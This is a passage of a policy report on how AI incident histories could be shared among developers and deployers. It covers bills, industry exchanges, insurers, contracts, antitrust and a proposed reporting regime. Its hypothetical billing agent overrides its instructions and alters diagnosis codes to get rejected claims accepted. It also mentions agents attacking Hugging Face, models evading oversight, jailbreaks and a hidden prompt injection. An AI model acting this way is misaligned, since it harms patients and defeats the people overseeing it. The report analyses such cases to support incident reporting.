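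#### The disputed meeting of 12 November

Accounts of a task force meeting on 12 November disagree about whether the government offered companies anything in return for reporting. *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, an article on the website of the software company Emergent, reported that officials urged federal agencies to limit AI companies' regulatory liability for 12 months if they voluntarily disclose critical incidents.

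In a more modest account, EconoTimes, citing Reuters, said task force members discussed how to encourage operators in banking, energy and emergency services to disclose vulnerabilities and attacks without worrying about the legal consequences. By its account, the task force discussed possible approaches but did not adopt a rule or create a new legal protection.

The account that cites Reuters is more credible. Emergent dates the meeting to 14 November, a Saturday, but also calls it "the Thursday meeting", which fits the 12th. The accounts could still be partly compatible, because officials may have urged agencies to be lenient without making a binding decision. A company's lawyers would be unwise to rely on such leniency, because an agency can reverse its position, and advice to federal agencies would not stop a state attorney general or an injured patient from suing.

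The accounts also differ on who would benefit. Emergent describes leniency for AI companies, while EconoTimes refers to operators, who may deploy AI themselves. But the discussion EconoTimes describes was about AI-powered attacks on those operators, so a bank whose own AI agent had altered its customers' records might get no protection even if the idea became law.

### Bills in Congress

Merken and Scarcella describe a federal bill that would require AI companies to report dangerous behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight. Unlike most of California's categories, this requirement depends on what the model did, whether or not anyone was hurt, so it might have covered the Hugging Face attack. It is less clear whether the bill would cover the billing agent, because anyone who checked the edit log could see that the agent had broken its instructions. Even if it did, the duty to report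 would fall on AI companies, not on hospitals.

The news publication Transformer described three larger proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), none of which was law as of 4 December. They are Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act; Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require approval before a company releases an advanced model; and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in place.

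The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This could do more for patients than a reporting duty, because developers would have a strong financial reason to prevent harm. But liability would also make a candid account of an incident more useful to anyone suing the developer. Unless the final bill protects such accounts, it could strengthen the fear of lawsuits that McGregor blames for companies' silence. Embedded evaluators would partly offset this effect at the developers, but hospital A would have no such evaluators.

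## Can companies share AI incident histories without a new law?

Companies can share incident histories without a new law, and the largest AI developers already exchange some related information. But deployers are not part of that exchange, and the most detailed proposal that would include them is still a draft. For now, hospital B's best chance of hearing about the billing agent is probably through its own purchase contract.

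### The developers' exchange

The Frontier Model Forum and its members' lawyers took about a year to settle what the companies could tell one another. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the agreement covers model weaknesses, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards), and threats from people trying to break into or manipulate models. It also covers capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping somebody make a biological weapon.

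The Frontier Model Forum's agreement lets recipients use shared information for only nine purposes, all related to safety or security, such as testing models and improving safeguards. This presumably reassures a company that its rivals won't use an admission to win customers. The Forum's February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reports that members have confidentially exchanged collections of jailbreaks, safety protocols and information about security vulnerabilities.

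Hospital A's problem would hardly fit this agreement, which focuses on dangers to national security and public safety. Even if the model's developer reported the fault, only the Forum's members would see the report. The Forum plans to try sharing with outsiders, "starting with other frontier AI companies". Hospital B might benefit from a better model, but it would not learn why the model had changed.

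The Forum argues that voluntary sharing generally works better than compulsory reporting for near misses and minor incidents. That is reasonable, but the Forum's own channel leaves out most of both. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to create a standards body without government oversight by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Such a body could require its members to tell customers about incidents, but the developers would be setting that rule for themselves.

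### The SAFE proposal

Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July 2026, six days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. On 4 August the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source software projects, published the alliance's draft for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) and asked for comments. Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the drafting, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). Unlike the Forum's agreement, SAFE would be open to deployers. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026) lists enterprise customers and critical infrastructure operators among the proposed members.

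Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) and Cybersecurity Dive describe the timetable that members would follow.

| Deadline | What a member would do |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notify the organisations affected |
| 72 hours | Notify customers of a credible data exposure |
| 4 business days | Send SAFE a confidential first report |
| 30 days | Publish preliminary facts, if security, legal and investigative constraints allow |
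| 90 days | Report progress on the remedy |

Hospital B would most likely learn something from the 30-day report, but hospital A might never have to write one. The draft's main triggers fit the summer's break-ins. Members would report an AI system that enters someone else's system without authorisation, exposes confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects it shouldn't. But the billing agent altered hospital A's own records, through a login the hospital had given it. Members would also report certain near misses, and hospital A could presumably volunteer an account.

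SAFE could help hospital B even without naming the product. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) explains that the exchange would look for recurring failures and might publish tests and recommended configurations. If several hospitals reported similar trouble, SAFE could recommend giving billing agents a read-only login.

The software company TinyFish objects that SAFE lacks the independent custodian and the waiver of penalties that made aviation reporting work. Reports would go to the alliance, and under the draft "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights". A patient's lawyer could therefore demand the logs that hospital A had preserved for SAFE. TinyFish adds that removing identities is so far only a design principle.

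The objection about custody is fair, because Hospital A would be confiding in a body whose members include technology companies that might want to sell it something. The alliance partly addressed this on 2 September by moving under the Linux Foundation's governance, which is meant to keep any one vendor from controlling it. The comparison with aviation is less convincing on lawsuits, because NASA's scheme doesn't protect airlines from being sued by injured passengers either. But NASA's scheme excludes accidents, whereas SAFE would cover events that had already harmed someone and ask members to publish the facts within a month. Its members would therefore be more exposed than pilots are.

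A private scheme can still offer some protection by contract. SAFE's members could agree not to sue one another over honest reports, and to waive confidentiality clauses that would block those reports. But such agreements can't bind a patient, a regulator or a developer that stays outside. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were all absent when the alliance started (Uko, 2026, *OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic absent from Nvidia-led Open Secure AI Alliance*).

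An Nvidia security executive told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that people wanted to share. But joining an alliance is much easier than sending it reports of one's own mistakes, so the number of members is a poor guide to how many reports would arrive. Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still presents SAFE as a current request for comments, and no revised draft seems to have followed.

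### An information-sharing centre for AI

Many industries already have an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), a membership body that collects reports of cyberattacks from its members and sends out warnings. Hospitals have Health-ISAC, whose members apparently kept sharing when federal legal protection lapsed in 2025. If hospitals A and B both belonged, they could share incidents through a channel their security staff already trusted. But Health-ISAC deals mainly with attacks, and the billing agent incident involved no attacker, so the clerk who noticed the altered codes might not think to tell the security team.

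An industry's centre also receives reports only from that industry. Suppose the model inside the billing agent also runs a bank's loan software and an insurer's claims software, and it alters records in all three places. Each industry's centre would receive one odd report, while a centre for AI would receive three about the same model. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI centre led by the Department of Homeland Security, though its purpose was to share information about security threats to critical infrastructure.

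Longpre and Appel (2025) make a similar case in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* about flaws that independent researchers find. They note that researchers often don't report flaws, or tell only one developer when several have the same problem. They propose a Disclosure Coordination Center that would take reports in a standard form and send them to everyone affected. The centre could also pass on deployers' reports, but it would have to know who uses which model, and many companies don't know which models are in the software they buy.

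### What insurers could collect

An insurer is one of the few outsiders to whom hospital A has a strong reason to tell the truth. When the hospital applies for cover, the insurer can ask on the form which AI agents the hospital uses, what they can edit and what has gone wrong with them. A false answer could allow the insurer to cancel the policy or refuse a claim. Neither *B* nor *S* in the earlier inequality for references is therefore close to zero, because the hospital gains cover by speaking (*B*) and risks losing it by staying silent (*S*).

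If hospital A later claims for the cost of restoring its records, the insurer will want to know what happened before agreeing to pay. It can ask for the logs, the version and the permissions, which are much the same details that hospital B needs. An insurer that covers several hundred hospitals could compile incident histories that no single deployer has, and could require hospital B to restrict the agent's login as a condition of cover.

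Claims files will miss most incidents, because many cost less than the customer's deductible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent alters records at 100 hospitals, ten of them make a claim, and five insurers share the market equally. Each insurer would see about two claims. Insurers could learn of more incidents from application forms, but only those that hospitals had noticed. An insurer that excludes AI from its policies will see no claims. Since January 2026, standard wording has been available to American insurers for excluding generative AI from general liability policies.

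Pooling, which *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends, would give all five insurers ten claims to learn from. An insurer might still prefer to keep its files private, partly because it owes its customers confidentiality. Also, if it alone knows that the billing agent is risky, it can charge the agent's users more, or avoid them, while its rivals underprice the risk. But insurers have overcome such reluctance before. American property insurers have long pooled loss data, and seven large insurers founded CyberAcuView in 2021 to do something similar for cyberattacks. These pools mainly serve the insurers, so hospital B might see its premium rise without learning about the incidents behind the increase.

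### Two clauses for a contract

Hospital B could ask the developer. Its purchase contract could require the developer to list every known incident and near miss involving the agent, by release, and to report new ones while the contract lasts. Asking the developer has a large advantage over asking hospital A, because the developer may have heard from all its customers and wants to make the sale. Hospital B would also learn something from a refusal to answer.

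The developer also has an obvious reason to leave things out. Suppose that the contract would earn it $200,000, and that an honest list would cut its chance of winning the contract from 60% to 40%. Honesty then costs it

(0.6 − 0.4) × $200,000 = $40,000

on average. Suppose also that concealment has a one in ten chance of coming to light after causing hospital B a loss of $500,000. If the developer has to pay the full loss, concealment costs it $50,000 on average, so it should be honest. If the contract limits its liability to the last year's fees, say $150,000, concealment costs only $15,000. Limits like this are common in software contracts, so hospital B's lawyers should exclude the disclosure clause from the limit. (A deliberate lie might also be fraud, which such limits seldom cover.)

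The clause covers only the incidents the developer knows about, so it might discourage the developer from looking for more. Hospital B could reduce that problem by also asking how the developer collects complaints and how many hospitals have cancelled.

A different clause would make it easier for hospital A to speak. When the hospital buys the agent, the developer could agree that confidentiality terms don't stop the hospital from describing incidents to other deployers, and that the developer won't sue over statements made in good faith. In return, the developer could ask for notice and a chance to reply. Hospital A would have to negotiate this before it had any trouble. The clause would remove a legal obstacle but give the hospital no reason to speak, and the reference immunity statutes did roughly the same. The buyer's right to ask therefore seems more promising. Aid agencies, similarly,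 answer one another's questions because they have promised to.

A single hospital may have little chance of changing a large developer's standard terms. But most American hospitals buy through group purchasing organisations, which negotiate for many members. If one of these required both clauses in its contracts, even a small hospital could get them without hiring a lawyer.

### What competitors may tell one another

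Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that restrain trade. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) explains that courts condemn some agreements automatically, such as those that fix prices or divide up a market. They judge most others by weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. A court would probably judge an exchange of incident accounts this way, and the exchange would have obvious benefits.

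The legal risk comes mainly from what companies share or agree on alongside the incident history. Hospital A could tell hospital B what the agent did and let it decide for itself how to respond. The risk would be much greater if the hospitals agreed not to buy from the developer again, or compared the prices they had paid. Even a plain incident history can contain commercially sensitive information. A competitor could learn from hospital A's figure of 20,000 claims how much business the hospital does. Hospital A could instead report a rate of one altered record in 500 claims, with a rough indication of volume, which would be nearly as useful to hospital B.

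For developers, the hardest case is an agreement to stop work together when a model proves dangerous. Felstead warned in March 2026 that a court could readily treat such a pause as an illegal restriction of output. In September, four paying customers made much the same accusation in a lawsuit on behalf of subscribers nationwide, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They allege that the four companies agreed to slow AI development, largely on 12 September, and so made subscriptions less valuable. On that day Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a coordinated slowdown, and the other companies' leaders publicly agreed.

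*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the subscribers who sued object to companies agreeing to slow down, not to a company slowing down by its own choice. Their complaint therefore does not directly threaten incident sharing. But a developer that delayed its own model after hearing about a competitor's incident might have to show that it had decided alone.

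#### Guidance or an exemption

Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that companies didn't need to wait for an exemption before starting work. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, has also asked its panel of antitrust experts whether safety cooperation fits within existing law or needs clearer guidance from the agencies (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Antitrust*).

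Felstead's analysis suggests a reason to prefer guidance to an exemption, although Felstead would also consider legislation. If most safety cooperation would survive a court's scrutiny anyway, an exemption would mainly benefit the agreements that most need scrutiny. Lawyers may still advise against lawful cooperation when the rules are unclear. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and asked for comments on new ones in February 2026. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt*, several experts on the Chamber's panel wanted the agencies to restore their guidance on safe harbors. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked in its reply to the agencies for explicit safe harbors for cooperation on AI safety and cybersecurity. The International Center for Law & Economics argued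 that unclear rules do harm mainly by leading companies to narrow, delay or never begin projects. If so, a count of lawsuits would miss most of the harm.

Guidance would not have stopped the September lawsuit, because it only describes what the agencies intend to do, and private plaintiffs can still sue. An existing law, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, reduces that risk for qualifying joint research. It limits damages to the plaintiff's actual loss, instead of the usual three times that amount, and courts cannot treat the research as automatically illegal. Felstead notes that the act covers the exchange of research information but excludes agreements to restrict output. Developers studying incidents together might qualify, but hospitals comparing their experience of a billing agent might find it harder to call that research.

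Companies may remain nervous whichever approach the government takes, as some did after Congress exempted the sharing of cyber threats.

### Small deployers and open-weight models

A dental practice that uses the same billing agent as hospital A is unlikely to join SAFE or to have a security team that reads an ISAC's warnings. It probably accepted the developer's terms by clicking a button. Its insurer may ask about AI, but a small policy doesn't justify many questions. The practice sends the agent too few claims to discover a rare fault by itself, so it would gain more than a large hospital would from other deployers' experience.

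Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers, create a different gap. A company that uses one may have no contract in which to demand an incident history, and the developer may have no customer list to notify. Users also modify these models, so a warning about the original may not apply to every version. The Linux Foundation wants SAFE's processes to apply equally to open and proprietary systems, and one of SAFE's drafters, Hugging Face, runs a site from which many people download open models. A warning on a model's download page would reach new users, but not a clinic that had downloaded the model a year earlier.

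## How could a sharing regime for AI incidents be designed?

A regime that served hospital B would collect a few basic facts from every organisation that runs a high-stakes agent, and invite fuller accounts of what went wrong. Both would go to a custodian with no power to punish. Buyers would have to check the records before giving such an agent access to anything important. Parts of this design have worked in other industries, but nobody has tried the whole design for AI.

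### Published designs

Wei and Heim offer the most systematic guide. They examine incident reporting systems in nine industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They describe each system by seven choices: its goal, who reports to whom, which type of incident it covers, how close to harm an event must come, whether reporting is compulsory, who knows the reporter's identity, and what the recipient does with a report.

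The goal of a reporting system constrains most of the other design choices. A system can help people learn from failures or hold somebody responsible for them. Wei and Heim find that few systems do both, because a regulator that asks companies to report their own failures and can also fine them will receive few reports. They suggest running separate systems. Hospital B needs one designed for learning, while a patient with a false diagnosis on file needs one designed for accountability. The study does not weigh the costs of reporting against the benefits, so it is more useful for deciding how to build a system than whether to build one.

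Dixon and Frase propose a mixed system with three reporting routes. Organisations would have to report certain incidents, individuals and groups could report others, and journalists, watchdogs and the public could also submit reports. Government, industry and non-profits would keep separate collections that follow a common standard. A follow-up from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sets out standard components for the reports. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* describes a similar split in existing systems, where businesses usually must report and users are only invited to.

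Other proposals are addressed to governments. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) has proposed that Congress set up a reporting system, arguing that the existing public databases suit public accountability better than government use. In Britain, Shaffer Shane recommended that the technology ministry build the capacity to investigate incidents, possibly with a pilot database that addresses the most urgent gap first. All these designs seem meant mainly to inform officials. Hospital B would benefit from them only if they also let buyers look up a product.

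### Ten design choices

In the table below, a choice is "evidenced" if a study or a working scheme in another field supports it, "inferred" if it follows from such evidence but nobody has tested it directly, and "untested" if it rests on reasoning alone. None of the ten choices has been trialled with organisations that deploy AI.

| Recommendation | Support | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Require basic facts and invite the rest | Evidenced | Paperwork, and somebody has to enforce it |
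| Trigger reports with events that software records | Inferred | Many trivial entries |
| Use a custodian that cannot punish | Evidenced | Public money, and a separate body for enforcement |
| Require a query before high-stakes use | Evidenced for use of the records, not for harm prevented | Box-ticking |
| Give each audience a different level of detail | Untested | Leaks and disputes over access |
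| Protect the analysis but not the facts | Inferred | Lawsuits over where the line falls |
| Withdraw protection for concealment or reckless falsehood | Inferred | Some honest reporters will worry |
| Void gag clauses | Evidenced for workers' reviews | Developers lose some control over information |
| Give the developer a right of reply, with a deadline | Untested | A short delay |
| Review entries after an update, but keep them | Untested | Staff time |

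### A duty or an invitation

Aviation's voluntary reporting system, with NASA as custodian, has received more than two million reports. The railways copied it, also with NASA as custodian, but only 23 of about 800 American railway companies took part, and some later withdrew because they thought it ineffective. A trusted custodian is not enough to make companies join. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing to join than the railways were, because they compete fiercely and have almost no labour unions, which help to run some of aviation's other reporting programmes.

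A legal duty to report produces reports more dependably. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that manufacturers with such a duty supply 90% of the reports in the FDA's central database. But legal duties usually cover only severe harm, so they might not cover hospital A's altered diagnoses, which may not have hurt anyone yet.

A sharing regime can compel reports and still treat reporters leniently, as European aviation law does. Pustozerova and colleagues point to a 2014 EU regulation that has both compulsory and voluntary reporting, requires de-identification and avoids punishing people who report. They think a similar approach could support the AI Act's reporting duty.

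Organisations could be required to file a short monthly return on their AI agents and invited to explain anything unusual. The requirement should cover deployers as well as developers, since a hospital that uses an agent may be the only organisation that knows a diagnosis is false. Officials would also have to penalise organisations that file nothing. Hospitals were threatened with penalties for failing to report doctors, but this achieved little because nobody carried out the threat.

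### Triggers that are hard to evade

Companies can easily avoid a duty that depends on a vague word. Wei and Heim describe an American regulator that asked car manufacturers for documents about safety defects without specifying which ones. The manufacturers denied that there were defects, or that the problems concerned safety, and one later recalled cars for the problem in question.

Precise exemptions can also leave gaps in reporting. Kesari's study of data breaches found that some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report them even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

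A rule that covered only "serious" AI incidents would invite the same arguments, because hospital A could call the altered codes a billing error. It would be harder to dispute that staff had reversed the agent's changes or switched it off. A monthly return could ask for:

- the release in use and the number of claims it processed
- how many of the agent's changes staff checked, and how many they reversed
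- how many of its actions other software blocked
- whether the agent is still in use

Software could fill in most of this. Hospital A's return would show 40 reversals followed by a shutdown, and the custodian could ask what had happened.

Counts also keep the volume of information manageable. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. Written accounts of every near miss would overwhelm the custodian, whereas a count takes almost no work. As with car crashes, a high count may only reflect better monitoring, so nobody should rank products by the raw figures.

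Significant incidents would still need their own reports. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests deadlines ranging from 24 hours for the most severe to 15 days for the mildest. But if the deadline runs from discovery, organisations have an incentive not to look for incidents. A report should therefore give the dates of the event, its discovery and the notice to those affected, which Hoefer treats as separate clocks. The monthly return is due whether or not anyone has looked, and a hospital that must report that it checked none of its agent's changes can't easily present that as a clean record.

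### Who should hold the reports

Regulators usually receive compulsory reports, while agencies without regulatory powers tend to run the systems meant for learning from incidents. Pilots trusted NASA partly because it could not punish them. Wei and Heim add that a regulator may not want many reports if they make its supervision look poor.

Formal independence may not be enough, however. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials at the US government's AI safety centre, an independent division of the Commerce Department, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. A hospital that relies on federal money might hesitate to send a candid account to a body in that position.

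An industry association would be convenient but raise the same doubts about independence as SAFE. A charity might earn more trust, but it could not make anyone file a return. The best candidate is probably a public body with a secure budget, no power to fine, and a legal ban on giving reporters' names to regulators. A regulator could then enforce the duty to file by checking only that each return had arrived.

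Anyone reporting an AI incident should also have to send the report to only one place. According to Wei and Heim, 22 American federal agencies have introduced at least 45 requirements to report cyber incidents, some of which overlap. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center is a better model because it takes reports of pollution, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea, then passes each one to the right agency.

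### Checking before use

An AI system's incident record helps only if organisations read it before deploying the system. American hospitals must check a doctor's record and airlines must check a pilot's, so a similar rule could require organisations to check an agent's record before letting it change medical records, move money or control equipment. The rule could not sensibly cover every agent, because people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026, as Matias and Zhang report.

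No American law seems to require such a query, but a saved one would help hospital B show prosecutors that it had taken care. Smalley (2026), in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*, reports that under Justice Department guidance issued on 3 December, companies should be ready to explain their AI tools to prosecutors.

The answer to a query should state how widely the agent has been used and how much of its work has been checked. "No incidents reported" means much more if eighty hospitals have checked samples from two million claims than if three clinics use the agent and none of them checks its work. Hospital B should also have to write down what it changed after reading the record. Otherwise it may make the query and ignore the answer, much as some brokerages and police departments hire people they know have been dismissed.

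### Who sees what

To the levels of detail that Pustozerova and colleagues suggest, a sharing regime would add one for deployers.

| Audience | What they receive | When |
|---|---|---|
| People affected | What happened to their own records, and what the hospital has done about it | As soon as the hospital knows |
| Developer | Logs without patients' names, and a chance to reply | Within days |
| Current and prospective deployers | Release, permissions, sequence of events, counts and precautions | A short warning within days, the full record within a month |
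| Regulators | Notice of who has filed returns, and any urgent hazard | Monthly, or at once if urgent |
| Public | Product, type of fault, counts and status | After the developer's deadline to reply |

Information at the deployers' level will leak, because thousands of real buyers would have access to it and a journalist or competitor could register as a prospective buyer. The custodian should therefore put nothing there that would do serious harm if it became public.

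The best answer to the objection that details help attackers is to share the precautions and withhold the exact attack. Suppose a sentence hidden in an insurer's letter could make the billing agent rewrite diagnoses. Hospital B needs to know that it should remove the agent's edit access and treat insurers' letters with suspicion, but it doesn't need the sentence. Wei and Heim observe that sharing security flaws carries risks, while sharing safety hazards is essential to learning. Most faults like hospital A's involve no attacker, and describing them fully would give attackers little help.

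### Protecting the report without hiding the facts

In a survey of healthcare providers that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of doctors said they would be more likely to report incidents if reports were safe from discovery. People do not always predict their own behaviour accurately, so the true effect could be much smaller.

This protection would harm injured patients unless the law separated the facts from the hospital's analysis. The monthly return, the logs and the agent's permissions should stay open to discovery, and an injured patient should be able to get the same factual record that hospital B receives. The analysis of why nobody had restricted the login would stay out of court, even after hospital A had sent it to the custodian or another deployer. The law would also have to require deployers to keep logs for a minimum period.

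That mostly answers the objection that victims lose evidence, though a patient might still have to pay an expert to work out something the hospital already knows.

Litigation can also keep incidents secret. Wei and Heim note that manufacturers have used confidential settlements and broad protective orders, which restrict who may see evidence, to keep product defects from the public. The regime should not let a settlement delay or remove an entry.

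#### When protection should end

IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* pairs a safe harbor for developers with legal sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting. Negligence seems too strict a test for deployers, because a hospital could then lose its protection over a clerk's careless error. A better rule would withdraw protection from deployers that lie, show reckless disregard for the truth, or conceal an incident, for example by deleting logs.

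The rule would also have to specify that "recklessness" means recklessness in making the report. Hospital A may have been reckless to let the agent edit records, and it should answer to its patients for that, but its report should stay protected if it is honest. Otherwise hospitals would be discouraged from reporting the incidents that others could learn the most from.

The Trump administration is preparing a narrower safe harbor, according to 정 (2026), *美, AI 해킹 위협 대응⋯자진 신고 기업 법적 책임 완화 추진*, a Korean news report that cites Bloomberg. A planned presidential memorandum on voluntary reports of security flaws and incidents would direct agencies to review their policies so that they can limit the liability of people and companies that report to the government in order to repair or prevent damage. Agencies would have 12 months to act, and companies would remain responsible for fixing the problem.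 As described, the memorandum would not protect hospital A if it warned hospital B directly.

### Contracts, replies and updates

Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, federal regulators barred developers of certified health records software from restricting what customers may disclose about its security, its usability and their experience of it, with some exceptions. The billing agent might fall outside that rule, but a similar one could cover any agent that can read patients' records, while still letting developers protect source code and other trade secrets. Workers' reviews became franker after some states restricted non-disclosure agreements, which suggests that such laws can free people to give warnings they already want to give.

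The developer should have a fixed time to reply, perhaps ten days, and the custodian should publish the reply beside the account. Without a deadline, the developer could delay an entry by not answering.

When the developer issues a new release, the custodian should review the old entry. Suppose that release 4.2 altered one record in 500 claims and that release 4.3 is no better. The chance of seeing no altered records in 1,500 claims would then be

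(499/500)^1500 ≈ 0.05.

If the agent had edit access and somebody checked each claim, 1,500 clean claims would be fairly good evidence that the fault had become rarer. Claims handled with a read-only login would not count, since the agent could not have altered them. The custodian would want more than 1,500, because the alterations followed a rejected batch and probably come in clusters. It could then mark the entry "probably fixed" and leave it searchable.

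### False reports, retaliation and small practices

A competitor of the developer might file a false report. The custodian should therefore require reporters to give their names, but keep those names confidential. It could then check that a reporter uses the product, and ask for logs. Wei and Heim note that anonymous reports may be less reliable and can make follow-up impossible. A competitor could still buy the agent, provoke a failure and report it truthfully, but buyers would probably want to know about that failure.

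Developers might punish customers that report incidents by raising their prices, slowing their technical support or declining to renew their contracts. Leaving hospital A's name off the record gives it limited protection, because the developer may recognise the incident from its own logs. The law could presume that any such step within a year of a report was retaliation unless the developer proved otherwise. A small clinic might be afraid to sue, so a regulator should be able to bring the case. This proposal is untested, and a developer could probably disguise the reason for a modest price rise.

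A dental practice can't be expected to write incident analyses. It could be required to submit only the monthly return, which the developer would have to build into the product, and its insurer or purchasing group could make the query on its behalf. This would place little burden on the practice, but it is untested. The developer's own software would also be counting the developer's failures, so the custodian would have to compare some of those counts with the practices' records.

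### The hospital case, from event to query

Under such a regime, the blocked edit to the allergy list adds one to a count in hospital A's next return, without anyone having to write anything. When the clerk discovers the rewritten diagnoses, the hospital switches the agent off and restores the records as before, but it also saves the logs and tells the affected patients.

Within three days, hospital A reports to the custodian, in half a page, that the agent changed diagnoses against its instructions, that its login allowed edits and that nobody yet knows why it made the changes. The custodian confirms that the hospital uses the product and forwards the report to the developer. It also warns the agent's other users to check whether the logins they gave it allow edits. Wei and Heim think phased reporting, with a quick notice first and the details later, may suit severe AI incidents. It also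 suits this incident, because the other users can check the logins before anyone knows the cause.

A month after the shutdown, hospital B is about to sign its contract. It looks up the agent and finds this entry:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Product | Billing agent, release 4.2 |
| Status | Open. The developer has issued release 4.3, but nobody has confirmed the fix |
| Source | One hospital. The custodian knows its identity and has checked its logs |
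| Event | After an insurer rejected claims, the agent changed diagnosis codes until the insurer accepted them. Its instructions forbade edits |
| Dates | Began 2 March, discovered 23 March, reported 25 March |
| Count | 40 altered records in 20,000 claims, all with edit access |
| Use elsewhere | 15,000 claims at another hospital with read-only access, no altered records |
| Precaution | Remove edit access, or have a person approve each change |
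| Developer's reply | The installation guide advises against edit access. Release 4.3 blocks changes to diagnosis codes |
| Next review | After at least 1,500 checked claims on release 4.3 with edit access |

Hospital B can still buy the agent, so the developer keeps the sale. If the hospital expects to process 20,000 claims and the rate is the same, giving the agent edit access would lead to about 40 altered records. The hospital chooses a read-only login instead, which has almost no downside for it, and saves the query.

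If the clerk had missed the altered codes, hospital A's return would have shown no reversals, and hospital B would have found a clean record when it searched for the product.

### Estimating what nobody reports

A custodian can use capture-recapture, a method for counting animals, to estimate how many incidents it is missing. Ecologists catch some fish, mark them, release them and later catch a second sample. If a third of the second sample carries marks, the first catch was probably about a third of all the fish.

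*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* recommends using independent databases to check industry's reports. Capture-recapture would quantify that check by estimating the total number of AI incidents from the overlap between two lists. The first would be the reports to the custodian, and the second would be a list compiled independently, for example from patients' complaints or news stories.

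Suppose that deployers report 60 incidents in a year, researchers find 40 independently, and 12 appear on both lists. Deployers had reported 12 of the researchers' 40 incidents, or 30%. If they reported 30% of all incidents, the total is

60 / 0.30 = (60 × 40) / 12 = 200.

The two lists together contain 60 + 40 − 12 = 88 different incidents, so about 112 are on neither. The estimate is rough because the overlap is small. Even if every assumption holds, a standard approximation gives a 95% range of roughly 120 to 265 for the total number of incidents.

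The most important assumption is that the two sources are independent, meaning that an incident on one list is no more or less likely than any other to be on the other list. Let *N* be the true total, *p* the chance that a deployer reports an incident and *q* the chance that researchers find it. If the sources are independent, the expected overlap is *Npq*, and the calculation recovers the true total:

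(*Np* × *Nq*) / *Npq* = *N*.

In practice, conspicuous incidents are more likely to reach both lists, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. Suppose there are really 500 incidents, 100 of them conspicuous. Deployers report 50 of the conspicuous ones, researchers find 24, and 12 are on both lists. Of the 400 hidden incidents, deployers report 10 and researchers find 16, with almost no overlap. The totals are again 60, 40 and about 12, so the custodian would estimate 200 incidents and miss the other 300.

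Calculating the two groups separately would help with the conspicuous incidents, where 50 × 24 / 12 gives the correct total of 100. There may be no overlap among the hidden ones, and the formula would then divide by zero.

Dependence between the lists can also make the estimate too high. If researchers concentrate on hospitals that never report, the overlap will be too small. With 6 incidents on both lists instead of 12, the estimate would double to 400. De-identification can cause a similar error. If removing the hospital's name and the date prevents the custodian from recognising 4 of the 12 shared incidents, the overlap falls to 8 and the estimate rises to 300. The custodian therefore needs to privately keep enough detail to match the lists.

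Other industries have achieved high reporting rates. A study cited by Wei and Heim estimated that the FAA's systems received reports of 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. The reporting rate for AI incidents will probably be lower, because a changed diagnosis code is much harder to notice than a collision with a bird.

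Random audits would be a better second source than news stories, because hospitals' willingness to report would not affect which claims the auditors examined. This is an inference from sampling theory, and nobody seems to have tried random audits for AI incidents. If one claim in 500 involved an altered record, auditors would have to compare about 20,000 claims with patients' charts to find 40 altered records. They could avoid most of that work by checking only the edits that an agent made after an insurer rejected a claim, but then they would find only the kind of fault that hospital A had already reported.
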